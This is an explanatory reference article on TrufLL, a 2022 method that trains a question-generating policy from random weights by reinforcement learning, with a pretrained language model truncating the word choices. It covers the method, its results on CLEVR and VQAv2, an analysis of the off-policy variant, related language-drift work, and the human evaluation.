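# Olivier Pietquin and TrufLL: training a language generator by truncated reinforcement learning

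## What TrufLL is and how it trains a model

TrufLL (TRUncated ReinForcement Learning for Language) is a method for training a program to write text from rewards alone. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that led to higher rewards. When the program writes text, the actions are words, and there are usually far too many for trial and error to work. TrufLL therefore uses a second, already trained language model to cut the learner's choices to a handful of words at every step. The learner starts from random weights and is never trained on examples of the text it is supposed to write.

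Martin, Quispe and colleagues presented TrufLL in *Learning Natural Language Generation with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2022. Of the six authors, Alice Martin, Guillaume Quispe, Charles Ollion and Sylvain Le Corff worked at two French engineering schools, École Polytechnique and Télécom SudParis. Florian Strub was at DeepMind, and Olivier Pietquin, the last author, was at Google Brain.

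Pietquin had by then spent years working on RL for dialogue systems. Earth Species Project's page *Olivier Pietquin* describes earning a doctorate in Mons, holding a professorship in France, moving to DeepMind in 2016, and then becoming Google Brain's first hire in France. By 2024 Pietquin was at Cohere, a language model company; The Org's profile *Olivier Pietquin* gives the dates as December 2023 to December 2024. Earth Species Project, which applies machine learning to animal sounds, now lists Pietquin as AI Research Director, and *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, October 2026) also gives that affiliation.

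The usual method in 2022 had two stages: supervised training on human-written examples of the task, then RL to raise some score. TrufLL was designed to drop the first stage, partly because it requires labeled data. The TrufLL paper also blames supervised training for flaws in the finished model, such as exposure bias (a model that has only ever continued human sentences copes badly with its own mistakes), and notes that applying RL afterward can make the model's language drift away from natural language.

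### Writing a question as a series of decisions

The paper tests TrufLL on visual question generation. The program receives an image and an answer, such as a photograph of a black cat and the word "black", and must write a question that the answer fits.

RL requires this task to be broken into states, actions and rewards. The state is the image, the answer, and the words written so far. The action is the next word. The model being trained is called the policy, or sometimes the agent in the paper. It gives every possible next word a probability based on the current state, draws a word using those probabilities, and adds it to the state. This repeats until the question is finished.

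The policy receives a reward only after that. A separate visual question answering (VQA) model takes the image and the new question and predicts an answer. The authors used two datasets. In CLEVR, which has computer-generated images of simple solids and a vocabulary of 86 words, the reward is 1 if the predicted answer matches the target and 0 otherwise. VQAv2 has photographs, open-ended questions, 14,810 words and 3,149 possible answers, so the authors made the reward less strict. If the VQA model ranks the target answer in place r, the reward is e^(−r/2) for r up to 10 and 0 beyond that.

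An untrained policy spreads its probability almost evenly over 14,810 words, so it has almost no chance of producing a useful question. The chance of producing one particular five-word question is 1 in 14,810⁵, or roughly 1 in 7 × 10²⁰. Even if a billion different five-word strings would work, the chance per attempt would be about one in a trillion, and training on VQAv2 lasted 100,000 attempts. The VQA model returns an answer to any string, even nonsense, so gibberish is sometimes rewarded by luck, but such rewards carry almost no information about which words to prefer. The policy trained this way on VQAv2 mostly ended up repeating the word "Amazing".

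The policy learns from rewards by a policy gradient method. For each word in a finished question, the method computes an advantage: the reward collected from that word onward, minus the reward that a learned estimator predicted at that point. Training raises the word's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Since the reward comes only at the end and the method doesn't discount it, every word in a question, such as "What", "color" or "cat", is credited with the same total reward, and the words' advantages differ only because the estimator's predictions differ.

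The authors used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It tracks the ratio between a word's new probability and its probability before the update:

ρ = π_new(word | state) / π_old(word | state)

and it maximizes the average of

min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and clip holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. On CLEVR the authors set ε to 0.02. Take a word that the policy drew at probability 0.20 and that turned out well. The objective grows as the new probability rises to 0.204, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. For a word that turned out badly, the incentive stops at 0.196. These are small steps (on VQAv2, with ε at 0.01, they are smaller still), and the authors arrived at them by a search over values up to 0.9. The full training loss has two further terms, one to train the estimator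 and an entropy term that keeps the policy from settling on a few words too early.

RL on text often includes one more ingredient, a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π ‖ f) = Σ π(w) · log( π(w) / f(w) )

summed over all words w, where f is a reference language model. Multiplied by a weight λ and added to the loss, it makes the policy pay for straying from the reference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind much of the tuning of large language models, trains a model against a reward learned from human preferences, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, a paper Pietquin co-wrote, describe PPO as its standard method.

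### One step of TrufLL

TrufLL keeps PPO but restricts which words the policy can choose from. Suppose the policy has written "what color is the". The truncating language model uses those four words to assign every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a truncation function selects the allowed words from these probabilities. The policy computes its own scores from the image, the answer and the text, renormalizes them over the allowed words so that they add up to one, and samples the next word. Once a batch of questions is complete and the rewards have been computed, PPO updates this truncated policy.

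Martin and colleagues write the renormalization as a masked softmax. A softmax turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The printed formula multiplies each logit by a mask m, which is 1 for allowed words and minus infinity for the rest. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a negative logit times minus infinity is plus infinity, so a forbidden word could get all the probability. The formula must mean that excluded logits are set to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials, and so their probabilities, zero.

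The authors compared four truncation functions:

- Top-k keeps the k words that the language model rates most likely.
- The probability threshold keeps every word whose probability is above a cutoff α.
- Top-p goes down the list from the most likely word and stops as soon as the running total exceeds p.
- Sample-k draws k words at random from the language model, with replacement, and keeps whichever words came up.

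The table shows one step with invented numbers and a six-word vocabulary. The sample-k column shows one possible outcome, in which five draws gave cat, car, cat, run and cat.

| Next word | Language model | Top-k (k = 2) | Threshold (α = 0.05) | Top-p (p = 0.8) | Sample-k (k = 5) | Policy before | Policy after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.40 | keep | keep | keep | keep | 0.1 | 0.2 |
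| car | 0.30 | keep | keep | keep | keep | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| dog | 0.15 | – | keep | keep | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| sky | 0.10 | – | keep | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| run | 0.03 | – | – | – | keep | 0.3 | 0 |
| the | 0.02 | – | – | – | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The four words that remain after applying the threshold held 0.5 of the policy's original probability, so each word's probability doubles. "Run" was the policy's most probable word, but it can no longer be chosen. The remaining words keep their relative probabilities under the policy, so the policy will draw "car" twice as often as "cat", even though the language model gives "cat" a higher probability.

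"Car" remains a candidate because the truncating model doesn't take the photograph as input. It can predict that a noun follows "what color is the", but not that the picture shows a cat. The policy has to learn that from the reward. If it samples "cat", finishes the question, and the VQA model answers "black", PPO slightly raises the probability of "cat" in that state from 0.2. Over many such episodes, the policy learns to choose nouns that match the image.

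Top-k always keeps the same number of words, even though the number of reasonable next words varies. Many words could follow "how many other", but some phrases have only one reasonable continuation, and top-k with k = 10 would then admit nine bad words. The other three functions keep fewer words when the language model is confident and more when it isn't. On CLEVR, with an external language model (one trained on text other than the task's own questions), a threshold of 0.05 left an average of 3.3 words out of 86. Top-p at 0.85 and twenty random draws each left an average of 4.1.

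A threshold can also fail in the opposite direction. If the language model is unsure enough, no word clears the cutoff and the set is empty. One of the settings the authors tried, α equal to one divided by the size of the vocabulary, avoids this unless every word is equally likely, because that value is the average probability and some word must be above it. Sample-k is the only one of the four that uses randomness, and it sometimes lets unlikely words through. "Run", with a probability of 0.03, has a 14 percent chance of being drawn at least once in five draws and a 46 percent chance in twenty.

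For VQAv2, the researchers also tested a schedule that gradually narrows the choice of words during training. They raised the language model's temperature at the start, which flattens its probabilities and generally lets more words past the cutoff, then lowered it in stages.

When only the truncated policy is trained, a forbidden word has probability zero whatever its logit, so the update from that step doesn't directly change the logit. The policy in the table can't choose "run" after "what color is the", so it never learns that the word is a bad continuation. If the truncation is removed after training, "run" may reappear. The basic form of TrufLL therefore needs the language model at generation time too, and the authors tried an off-policy variant to remove that dependence.

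### Forbidding words and charging for them

A KL penalty also uses a language model to steer a policy, and the paper includes it as a baseline. This baseline trains a policy with PPO from random weights, without truncation, and penalizes it for diverging from the same language models that TrufLL uses to truncate. The two methods behave differently, as the table shows.

The policy's original probabilities have a KL divergence of about 0.89 from the language model's, nearly all of it due to "run" and "the". With the weight of 0.1 used on CLEVR, the penalty at this step would be about 0.09, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful question. The penalty discourages the policy from choosing "run", but training could still favor the word if it led to enough reward to outweigh the penalty, whereas the mask rules it out regardless of reward.

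Among the permitted words, however, a KL penalty constrains the policy more than TrufLL does. Suppose the policy learns to put all its probability on "sky", which the language model rated at 0.10. The KL divergence is then log(1/0.10), about 2.3, and the weighted penalty is 0.23. TrufLL applies no penalty, so its policy can depart from the language model's probabilities completely as long as it stays among the permitted words. The KL penalty applies to every departure, including those needed to fit the image.

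The mask helps an untrained policy by shrinking the search from the first episode. The KL penalty leaves all 14,810 words in play and pulls the policy toward a language model that can't see the image. In the VQAv2 training curves, the reward of the KL baselines stayed low throughout. Martin and colleagues similarly explain that the penalty encourages the policy to resemble the language model but doesn't teach it to write about the image.

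This is a harsh test of KL penalties, however. RLHF usually starts with a fluent policy, and the penalty only has to keep it near where it started. Here a randomly initialized network had to learn to write from the penalty. Its failure is a good argument for truncation when there is no pretrained policy, but a poor argument against using KL penalties in RLHF.

A drawback of the mask is that the policy can't use the right word if the truncating model gives it too low a probability, however much reward the word would bring. For example, given a photograph of a fire hydrant and the answer "red", a policy that can't use "hydrant" gets the reward only if it generates another question with the same answer.

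### How far "from scratch" holds

The authors changed how they describe this training. The preprint, Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021), is titled *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, though its abstract has "(almost) from scratch". Google's own publication list has the work as Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2022), *Natural Language Generation (Almost) from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, and lists it under AAAI rather than NAACL. In the official NAACL record, the title no longer includes "from scratch", and the abstract uses "without pre-training". The authors still use "from scratch" in the body of the paper, where they define it as training without the usual pre-training phase.

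On that definition it is accurate for the policy, but not for the system around it. The policy is a small recurrent network, with a single layer of 64 units for CLEVR and 256 for VQAv2, and it is not trained on any questions before RL begins.

The truncating model is pretrained, to begin with. For VQAv2 it is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which learned from a very large body of text. For CLEVR the authors trained a model on CLOSURE and CLEVR-Dialog, two datasets that share CLEVR's vocabulary and differ from it in how they phrase things. They count as external because they aren't the CLEVR questions themselves, but they are close relatives. (The authors also ran versions that truncate with a task language model, trained on the task's own questions. Those make no claim to do without task data.)

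The authors didn't fine-tune GPT-2, but they put 100 randomly chosen questions from the VQAv2 dataset in its prompt, after the words "Here are a few examples:", and conditioned every truncation decision on them. The preprint specifies that these questions came from outside the training set, which rules out copying from the training questions, but they are still human-written examples of the kind of text the policy has to produce. The authors also restricted GPT-2's output to the dataset's vocabulary, reducing it from 50,257 tokens to 14,810. The abstract's claim that the agent learns "without any task-specific prior knowledge" is hard to reconcile with the examples and the restricted vocabulary.

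The largest share of task data enters through the reward. The VQA models that judge the questions were trained on the task's dataset, on images paired with human questions and answers, as the authors state. The policy's inputs also draw on labeled data, since the target answers come from the dataset's reference answers and pretrained vision networks supply the image features. The method removes supervised training of the policy, which is a real change, but in these experiments it still needs a labeled dataset, VQAv2, to train the judge.

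The authors reply that the VQA model serves only as the environment. They argue that TrufLL would still work if a text game, an expert system or a person replaced it, with no task dataset behind the reward. That's plausible, since nothing in the algorithm depends on where the reward comes from, but they didn't test it. The only other reward they tested, on CLEVR, was BLEU, which measures word overlap with the dataset's own questions and so relies on them even more directly.

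## Automatic scores on two question-writing tasks

Martin and colleagues scored TrufLL's questions on CLEVR, which has a vocabulary of 86 words, and VQAv2, which has 14,810. On CLEVR the reward is all or nothing. On VQAv2 it depends on the target answer's rank. The reward is about 0.61 for first place, 0.37 for second and 0.08 for fifth, so a question that nearly works still gets some reward.

Each policy trained for 50,000 episodes on CLEVR and 100,000 on VQAv2. An episode is one complete question, of at most 20 words on CLEVR and 10 on VQAv2. The researchers tested the policies on 5,000 validation images from CLEVR and 20,000 from VQAv2. They dropped yes/no questions from both datasets because those two answers are far more common than the rest and could bias what the policies learned to ask.

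The paper compares TrufLL with five baselines. "Scratch" is PPO from random weights with the full vocabulary. Two more baselines add a KL penalty to it, one toward the task language model (Task-LM) and one toward the external language model (Ext-LM), which is GPT-2 on VQAv2. "Pretrain" is a policy trained on the dataset's questions with supervised learning, and "pretrain + RL" is that policy trained further with PPO. The paper calls the last two gold standards because they learn directly from human-written or template questions for the task.

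TrufLL has two versions, Task-LM and Ext-LM, and only Ext-LM is relevant to the claim that a policy can learn without task data.

### Task scores

The task score is the share of test questions for which the VQA model's top answer is the target answer. The table also gives CIDEr, which measures word overlap with the dataset's reference questions, and self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures overlap among ten questions that a policy generates for the same image and answer, so a high score means little variety.

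| Method | CLEVR score | VQAv2 score | CLEVR CIDEr | VQAv2 CIDEr | CLEVR self-BLEU | VQAv2 self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Pretrain + RL | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Scratch | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Scratch + KL (Task-LM) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Scratch + KL (Ext-LM) | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
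| TrufLL (Task-LM) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| TrufLL (Ext-LM) | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The clearest result is on VQAv2, where TrufLL outscores the baselines trained from scratch. With the same reward and number of episodes, PPO scores 0.01 on its own and 0.34 when GPT-2 restricts which words it can choose. Using a KL penalty toward GPT-2 instead leaves the score at 0.01.

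On CLEVR, both versions of TrufLL beat both baselines that were pretrained with supervised learning, but on VQAv2 both lose to them. TrufLL's 0.34 on VQAv2 is about a sixth below the 0.41 of pretrain + RL, and also below the 0.38 of the policy trained only to imitate questions. The authors nevertheless describe the VQAv2 performances as similar.

TrufLL's lead on CLEVR depends partly on how the policies generate text. The scores average three procedures: greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word; sampling from the policy's probabilities; and sampling ten questions and keeping the least surprising one, as measured by the external language model. On CLEVR, pretrain + RL gets 0.53 with greedy decoding and 0.40 with each of the others, while TrufLL with the external model (Ext-LM) gets 0.48 with all three. With greedy decoding alone, the Ext-LM version is therefore behind pretrain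 + RL, and the Task-LM version, at 0.57, is only slightly ahead. On VQAv2 the choice of procedure matters less, and pretrain + RL stays ahead under all three.

RL hardly changed the Pretrain + RL baseline on VQAv2. Its reward stayed nearly flat during training, and its score rose only from 0.38 to 0.41. Its learning rate, chosen after a search over settings, was 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of TrufLL's. Fine-tuning a supervised policy requires some caution, since large updates can ruin the language it has learned, but these results don't show how much a better fine-tuning method would have gained.

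Even a high task score is limited evidence, because the same VQA model supplies both the training reward and the test score, so a policy gets credit for exploiting that model's quirks. The scratch policy on CLEVR produces garbled text but scores 0.17. The same baseline trained with BLEU as the reward produces text about as garbled and scores 0.03. The difference suggests that PPO found strings that push the VQA model toward the target answer without being proper questions.

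A policy can also do fairly well on CLEVR by learning which kind of question suits which answer. CLEVR objects come in two sizes, so if the answer is "small", a question about the size of any object will be right about half the time. The paper's second performance measure is consistent with this. With the external model, the target was the VQA model's first answer in 48 percent of cases and among its first five in 93 percent. Sizes, materials and shapes each have at most three possible values on CLEVR, so a question of the right kind about the wrong object would usually still put the target in the top five. The score can't distinguish a policy that only matches question types to answers from one that uses the image. The tables also don't include a score for the reference questions, which would show how well a good question-writer could do under the same scoring.

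### Overlap with the reference questions, and variety

TrufLL's questions on VQAv2 share little wording with the references. Their CIDEr score is 0.11 with the task model and 0.04 with GPT-2, compared with 0.93 and 0.98 for the pretrained baselines. The gap is much smaller on BLEU, another measure of overlap, where TrufLL scores 0.21 and 0.18 and the baselines score about 0.30.

BLEU counts any matching sequence of words, including openings such as "what color is the". CIDEr gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset, which tend to name the things in a particular picture. TrufLL's questions therefore seem to have the usual form of a VQAv2 question but rarely mention the same things as the reference.

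A low CIDEr isn't necessarily a fault. Pietquin and his co-authors point out that two correct questions with the same answer may have no words in common. If a photograph shows a black cat on a black sofa, asking about the sofa is as good as asking about the cat. But a question that mentions nothing in the picture would get the same low CIDEr, so overlap metrics can't distinguish an original question from an irrelevant one. High overlap doesn't guarantee success, either. The scratch baseline with a KL penalty toward the task model has a CIDEr of 0.24 on VQAv2, higher than either version of TrufLL, but gets the target answer about a third as often.

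TrufLL's questions lack variety mainly on CLEVR, where its self-BLEU is 0.95, compared with about 0.45 for the pretrained baselines. Given the same image and answer ten times, a TrufLL policy writes nearly the same question each time. This explains why its CLEVR score changes so little between greedy decoding and sampling.

On VQAv2, TrufLL's self-BLEU is close to that of the pretrained baselines, and the authors conclude that CLEVR's small vocabulary and synthetic language probably cause TrufLL's lack of variety on that dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained policies used the same vocabulary on CLEVR and kept their variety. A more likely explanation is that the reward doesn't encourage a policy to produce other good questions once it has found one, and with only three or four words allowed at each step, it can settle on one quickly. Pretrain + RL started with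 varied questions and trained on CLEVR at a hundredth of TrufLL's learning rate, so it had less opportunity to lose that variety.

Self-BLEU can mislead too, because random words score as varied. The scratch policy has the lowest CLEVR value in the table, 0.14. To catch this, the paper also reports peakiness, the share of probability on the ten most frequent words. On CLEVR it is 0.26 for the scratch policy and at least 0.94 for all the others, so it separates random output from the rest but shows little about how the working policies differ.

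### Changing the mask, the reward and the starting point

The choice of truncation function involves a trade-off between the score and CIDEr. With the external model on CLEVR, the scores were 0.52 for top-k, 0.48 for the probability threshold, 0.45 for top-p and 0.41 for sample-k, while CIDEr rose from 0.15 for top-k to 0.46 for sample-k. The paper's main results use the threshold, although top-k had the higher score here. With the task model, the scores were closer together, between 0.50 and 0.54.

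Much of this seems to come from how many words the mask lets through. Top-k kept ten words at each step, while the other functions kept three to five on average. Doubling the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the average from 3.3 words to 2.1. The score fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.45, while CIDEr more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.74. When a policy has only two words to choose from, the truncating model mostly determines the text. But the CIDEr values with the external model varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.17 for the three dynamic functions, so small differences between those functions mean little.

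Starting with a looser mask on VQAv2 and tightening it during training did not raise the task score. With GPT-2, the three schedules scored between 0.29 and 0.33, compared with 0.34 for a fixed threshold. With the task model, the slowest schedule raised CIDEr from 0.11 to 0.23 but lowered the task score from 0.35 to 0.31. The authors see a slight overall benefit from some schedules, which is fair only if the language metrics count as much as the task score.

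Replacing the VQA reward with BLEU worked badly. On CLEVR, TrufLL with the task model reached a BLEU of 0.18, up from 0.17 with the VQA reward, but its task score fell from 0.56 to 0.17. With the external model, BLEU doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, while the task score fell from 0.48 to 0.07. A generated question can share many words with a reference question and still ask about the wrong property, so training on BLEU does little to help the policy match the answer.

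Combining TrufLL with supervised pretraining gave 0.61 on CLEVR, the best score in the paper, against 0.44 for pretrain + RL without truncation. On VQAv2 the combination gave 0.33, worse than both pretrain + RL and supervised training alone. The paper suggests that, with a large vocabulary, the language a policy learns from examples differs too much from the language it learns under truncation. Someone who already had labeled questions for a task like VQAv2 would have done better without TrufLL.

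### Removing the language model after training

To let the policy write without the truncating model, the authors tried to train the full policy on questions written by the truncated one. This is off-policy learning, which *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as improving one policy with data generated by a different one.

The truncated policy draws allowed words more often than the full policy would. Importance sampling corrects for such a mismatch by weighting each word: its probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that drew it. The authors put this correction into PPO's ratio. With π for the full policy and π⁻ for the truncated one, the new ratio for a word w is

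ρ̄ = [ π_new(w) / π_old(w) ] · [ π_old(w) / π⁻_old(w) ] = π_new(w) / π⁻_old(w)

The objective is otherwise the standard PPO objective, which takes the smaller of ρ̄·A and its clipped version and averages it over words sampled from the truncated policy. At test time, the full policy generates text without a mask. One variant adds a KL penalty toward the truncating model, with a weight of 0.05. In the next table, "allowed share" is the proportion of the full policy's probability that falls on words the mask would have allowed.

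| Task and truncating model | Score with truncation | Off-policy score | Allowed share | Off-policy + KL score | Allowed share with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, Task-LM | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| CLEVR, Ext-LM | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| VQAv2, Task-LM | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| VQAv2, Ext-LM | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

(Some on-policy rows in the paper's off-policy tables disagree with its main results. One gives a CIDEr of 0.06 where the main table has 0.66, and a block of VQAv2 rows repeats CLEVR numbers. The first column of scores follows the main tables.)

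On CLEVR, the policy mostly learned to stay within the allowed words by itself. But with a 96 percent chance of choosing an allowed word at each step, a ten-word question would have only a 66 percent chance of containing no forbidden words. The method failed on VQAv2. With an 8 percent chance at each step, about one five-word question in 300,000 would contain no forbidden words.

The authors observe that the VQAv2 policy samples incoherent words from outside the mask, but don't explain why it didn't learn to avoid them. The printed loss suggests a likely reason. The derivation below is this reference's own and assumes that the code matches the formula.

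Let Z be the total probability that the full policy puts on the allowed words. Truncation divides each allowed word's probability by Z:

π⁻_old(w) = π_old(w) / Z

At the start of an update the new policy is still identical to the old one, so the ratio for every allowed word is

ρ̄ = π_old(w) / π⁻_old(w) = Z

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues point out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that the ratio starts at 1 in ordinary PPO. In the earlier six-word example, truncation raised the probability of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.2, so its off-policy ratio would start at 0.5.

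For an untrained policy on VQAv2, Z is tiny. The main Task-LM experiment used a threshold of 0.005, which can admit at most 199 words, since 200 words with probabilities above 0.005 would add up to more than one. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over 14,810 words puts at most 199/14,810 of it, or 1.3 percent, on the allowed ones. This affects good and bad words differently:

- If a word turned out well, A is positive and the minimum is ρ̄·A. The policy still learns from the word, but the gradient is proportional to ρ̄, so it starts at no more than 1.3 percent of its usual size.
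- If a word turned out badly, A is negative and the minimum is the clipped term, 0.99·A with the authors' setting for VQAv2. That term is constant, so its gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing from the word.

Clipping normally cancels negative feedback only after an update has lowered a word's probability far enough, but here the ratio is already below the limit before the update begins.

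Forbidden words still get no direct feedback, because importance sampling can only reweight words that are in the data. A forbidden word's probability can fall when an allowed word's probability rises, since probabilities must sum to one, but for an untrained policy on VQAv2 those rises are very small.

Adam, the optimizer used to train TrufLL, could compensate for some of this. It adapts its steps to the size of recent gradients, so it would largely undo a uniform shrinkage. But the entropy term in the loss, which favors spreading probability over many words, doesn't shrink with Z. Its weight is 0.01, about the same as the factor on the positive feedback, which is at most 0.013, so it could limit what little learning remains.

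CLEVR has the same defect in a milder form. The task model's mask allowed an average of 4.4 of the 86 words, so Z would start at about 5 percent, and negative feedback would disappear there too. But each word starts with a probability of 1 in 86, about 170 times higher than on VQAv2. Positive feedback tends to move probability onto the allowed words, which increases Z and strengthens the next update. This could plausibly build up within 50,000 episodes on CLEVR, whereas the policy on VQAv2 had only twice as many episodes despite its much lower starting probabilities.

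The results with the KL penalty fit this account. The penalty applies to every word in the vocabulary, including words the truncated policy never draws, so it can directly lower the probability of forbidden words. With the task model on VQAv2, it raised the allowed share from 0.08 to 0.71, but the score rose only to 0.12, almost the same as the 0.11 of the baseline with a KL penalty and no truncation. At an allowed share of 0.71, a five-word question would still contain a forbidden word about four times out of five. The ratio would still start well below 0.99, so negative feedback would still be missing in most states. Martin and colleagues attribute the score of 0.00 with GPT-2 to a separate problem, numerical instability in the KL term.

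Clipping only the first factor, π_new/π_old, would restore the negative feedback, though still scaled by Z. It might also make matters worse, because lowering an allowed word's probability raises the probabilities of all the others, and in an untrained policy nearly all of those words are forbidden. Pietquin and his coauthors didn't test this change; they suggest regularization and stronger off-policy algorithms as future work. They conclude that truncation at test time remains crucial with a large vocabulary. For the Ext-LM version on VQAv2, this means running GPT-2 for every word that the much smaller policy generates.

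## Human ratings and the evidence on language drift

Language drift occurs when a model training for reward moves away from natural language. The reward measures success at a task, so nothing stops the model from adopting odd wording that succeeds as well as ordinary wording. Martin and colleagues list drift among the flaws of supervised training followed by RL and present TrufLL as a way to avoid those flaws. Their main evidence on the quality of TrufLL's language is a study in which people compared questions from five models.

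### Forms of drift and how researchers measured them

The term was in use by 2017, when Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017), called "language drifting" the major remaining problem with their method. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, later divided drift into three forms:

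- Structural drift breaks the grammar. One of their models, asked to describe a picture, wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word.
- Semantic drift changes what words mean. A translation model trained by Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child".
- Pragmatic drift changes how a model uses sentences that are fluent and true. In Lazaridou's experiments, a speaker model had to describe one of two pictures so that a listener model could pick it out. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both. The listener had trained alongside the speaker and still chose correctly, but a person could only guess.

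Lee and colleagues measured drift with a translation game. One model translates French captions into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both models first learn from human translations, then train with a reward that depends only on the German. The researchers compared the intermediate English with human English versions of the same captions to measure how far it had drifted. Reward training raised the German BLEU score from 16.30 to 24.51 and lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38.

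They then added a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered to 21.63, but the translator still lost content, turning "An old man wearing a black jacket" into an old man in a jacket. Adding a reward for English that matched the photograph raised the score to 23.65. Lee and colleagues concluded that a language model preserves syntax but not meaning. TrufLL could have the same problem, because its mask also comes from a language model without access to the image.

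Lazaridou and colleagues estimated pragmatic drift by comparing how often the listener model and human listeners picked the right picture. After reward training without a KL penalty, one speaker succeeded 82 percent of the time with its own listener and 62 percent with people. A gap could appear even when the speaker only chose among human-written captions. When training also changed the two models' vision networks, the listener scored 96 percent and people scored 88 percent.

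### Seeded Iterated Learning

Florian Strub and Olivier Pietquin had worked on drift before TrufLL, with Yuchen Lu, Soumye Singhal and Aaron Courville of the University of Montreal. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let a model drift for a short time and then pass on only part of what it has learned. Seeded Iterated Learning (SIL) starts from a pretrained model, the student, and repeats three steps:

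1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task reward.
2. Have the teacher produce a set of outputs, always taking its most probable word.
3. Train the student for a limited number of steps to imitate those outputs.

In the translation game, the teacher trained for 4,000 steps and the French–English student imitated it for only 200. The German translator then had 300 steps to adjust to the new student. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Regular patterns are easy to learn from limited exposure, and one-off irregularities tend to disappear.

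The next table gives the main results. Supervised self-play (S2P) is a rival method that trains on the task and the original human translations at the same time, weighting the human data by α.

| Method | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.5 |
| S2P, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| S2P, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 |
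| SIL | 28.29 | 29.4 |

SIL gained more than 12 points on the task and lost nothing on English. Its advantage over S2P is much smaller, since S2P with α = 1 scores within a point of it on German and slightly higher on English. In some runs, Lu and colleagues stopped SIL partway through and continued with the task reward alone. The English score soon fell sharply, so SIL has to keep running to limit drift.

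The second paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that SIL was much worse than S2P at predicting human translations. After pretraining, SIL's student learns only from teachers, not from human text, so it can write fluent English while growing less able to predict what a person would write. But S2P's English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 training steps, when the task and the human data had begun to push the model's weights in opposite directions.

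Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning (SSIL) combines SIL and S2P. The teacher trains on both the task reward and the human translations, and the student still only imitates the teacher. SSIL avoided the late collapse, ended with the highest English BLEU and kept a similar task score. It predicted human translations better than SIL, though not as well as S2P.

SIL and SSIL both protect language that a model has already learned from people. SIL needs human translations to start, and SSIL uses them throughout. TrufLL's policy starts with random weights, so it has no natural language that could drift. The question is whether it learns natural language at all when it is trained on reward and a mask limits which words it can choose.

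### What people preferred

In TrufLL's human study on VQAv2, 53 participants compared questions from five models: the two TrufLL versions, the two pretrained baselines, and the baseline trained from scratch with a KL penalty toward the task model. Each participant saw every pairing of the models once for each of three criteria: which question had better language, which better fitted the image and answer (grounding), and which differed more from the human reference question. The questions came from the first 50 that each model generated at test time.

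The table shows how often participants chose TrufLL with GPT-2 as the truncating model (Ext-LM) over each of the others.

| Compared with | Better language | Better grounding | Further from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain | 47% | 23% | 70% |
| Pretrain + RL | 47% | 40% | 64% |
| Scratch + KL (Task-LM) | 64% | 72% | 34% |
| TrufLL (Task-LM) | 62% | 53% | 55% |

Each percentage is based on about 53 judgments, so the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 13 points. The 47 to 53 split on language against either pretrained baseline therefore shows no clear difference, although a moderate preference in either direction could have gone undetected. That is a good result for a policy that never trained on a human-written question. On grounding, TrufLL clearly lost to supervised training alone, 23 percent to 77. Its 40 percent against pretrain + RL is within the margin of error of an even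 split.

Martin and colleagues count TrufLL's distance from the reference in its favor, as a sign of originality. But the KL baseline beat the four other models on this criterion, with questions such as "What zombie is on the mouse?" Like low word overlap, a large distance from the reference can mean that a question is irrelevant. TrufLL's low grounding suggests that irrelevance accounts for much of its distance.

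Participants also ticked questions they thought were ungrammatical. The paper reports that TrufLL (Ext-LM) wrote 15 percent of the ticked questions, pretrain 16, pretrain + RL 17, TrufLL (Task-LM) 24 and the KL baseline 27. It doesn't give the total number of ticked questions, so these shares don't show how often any model made a mistake.

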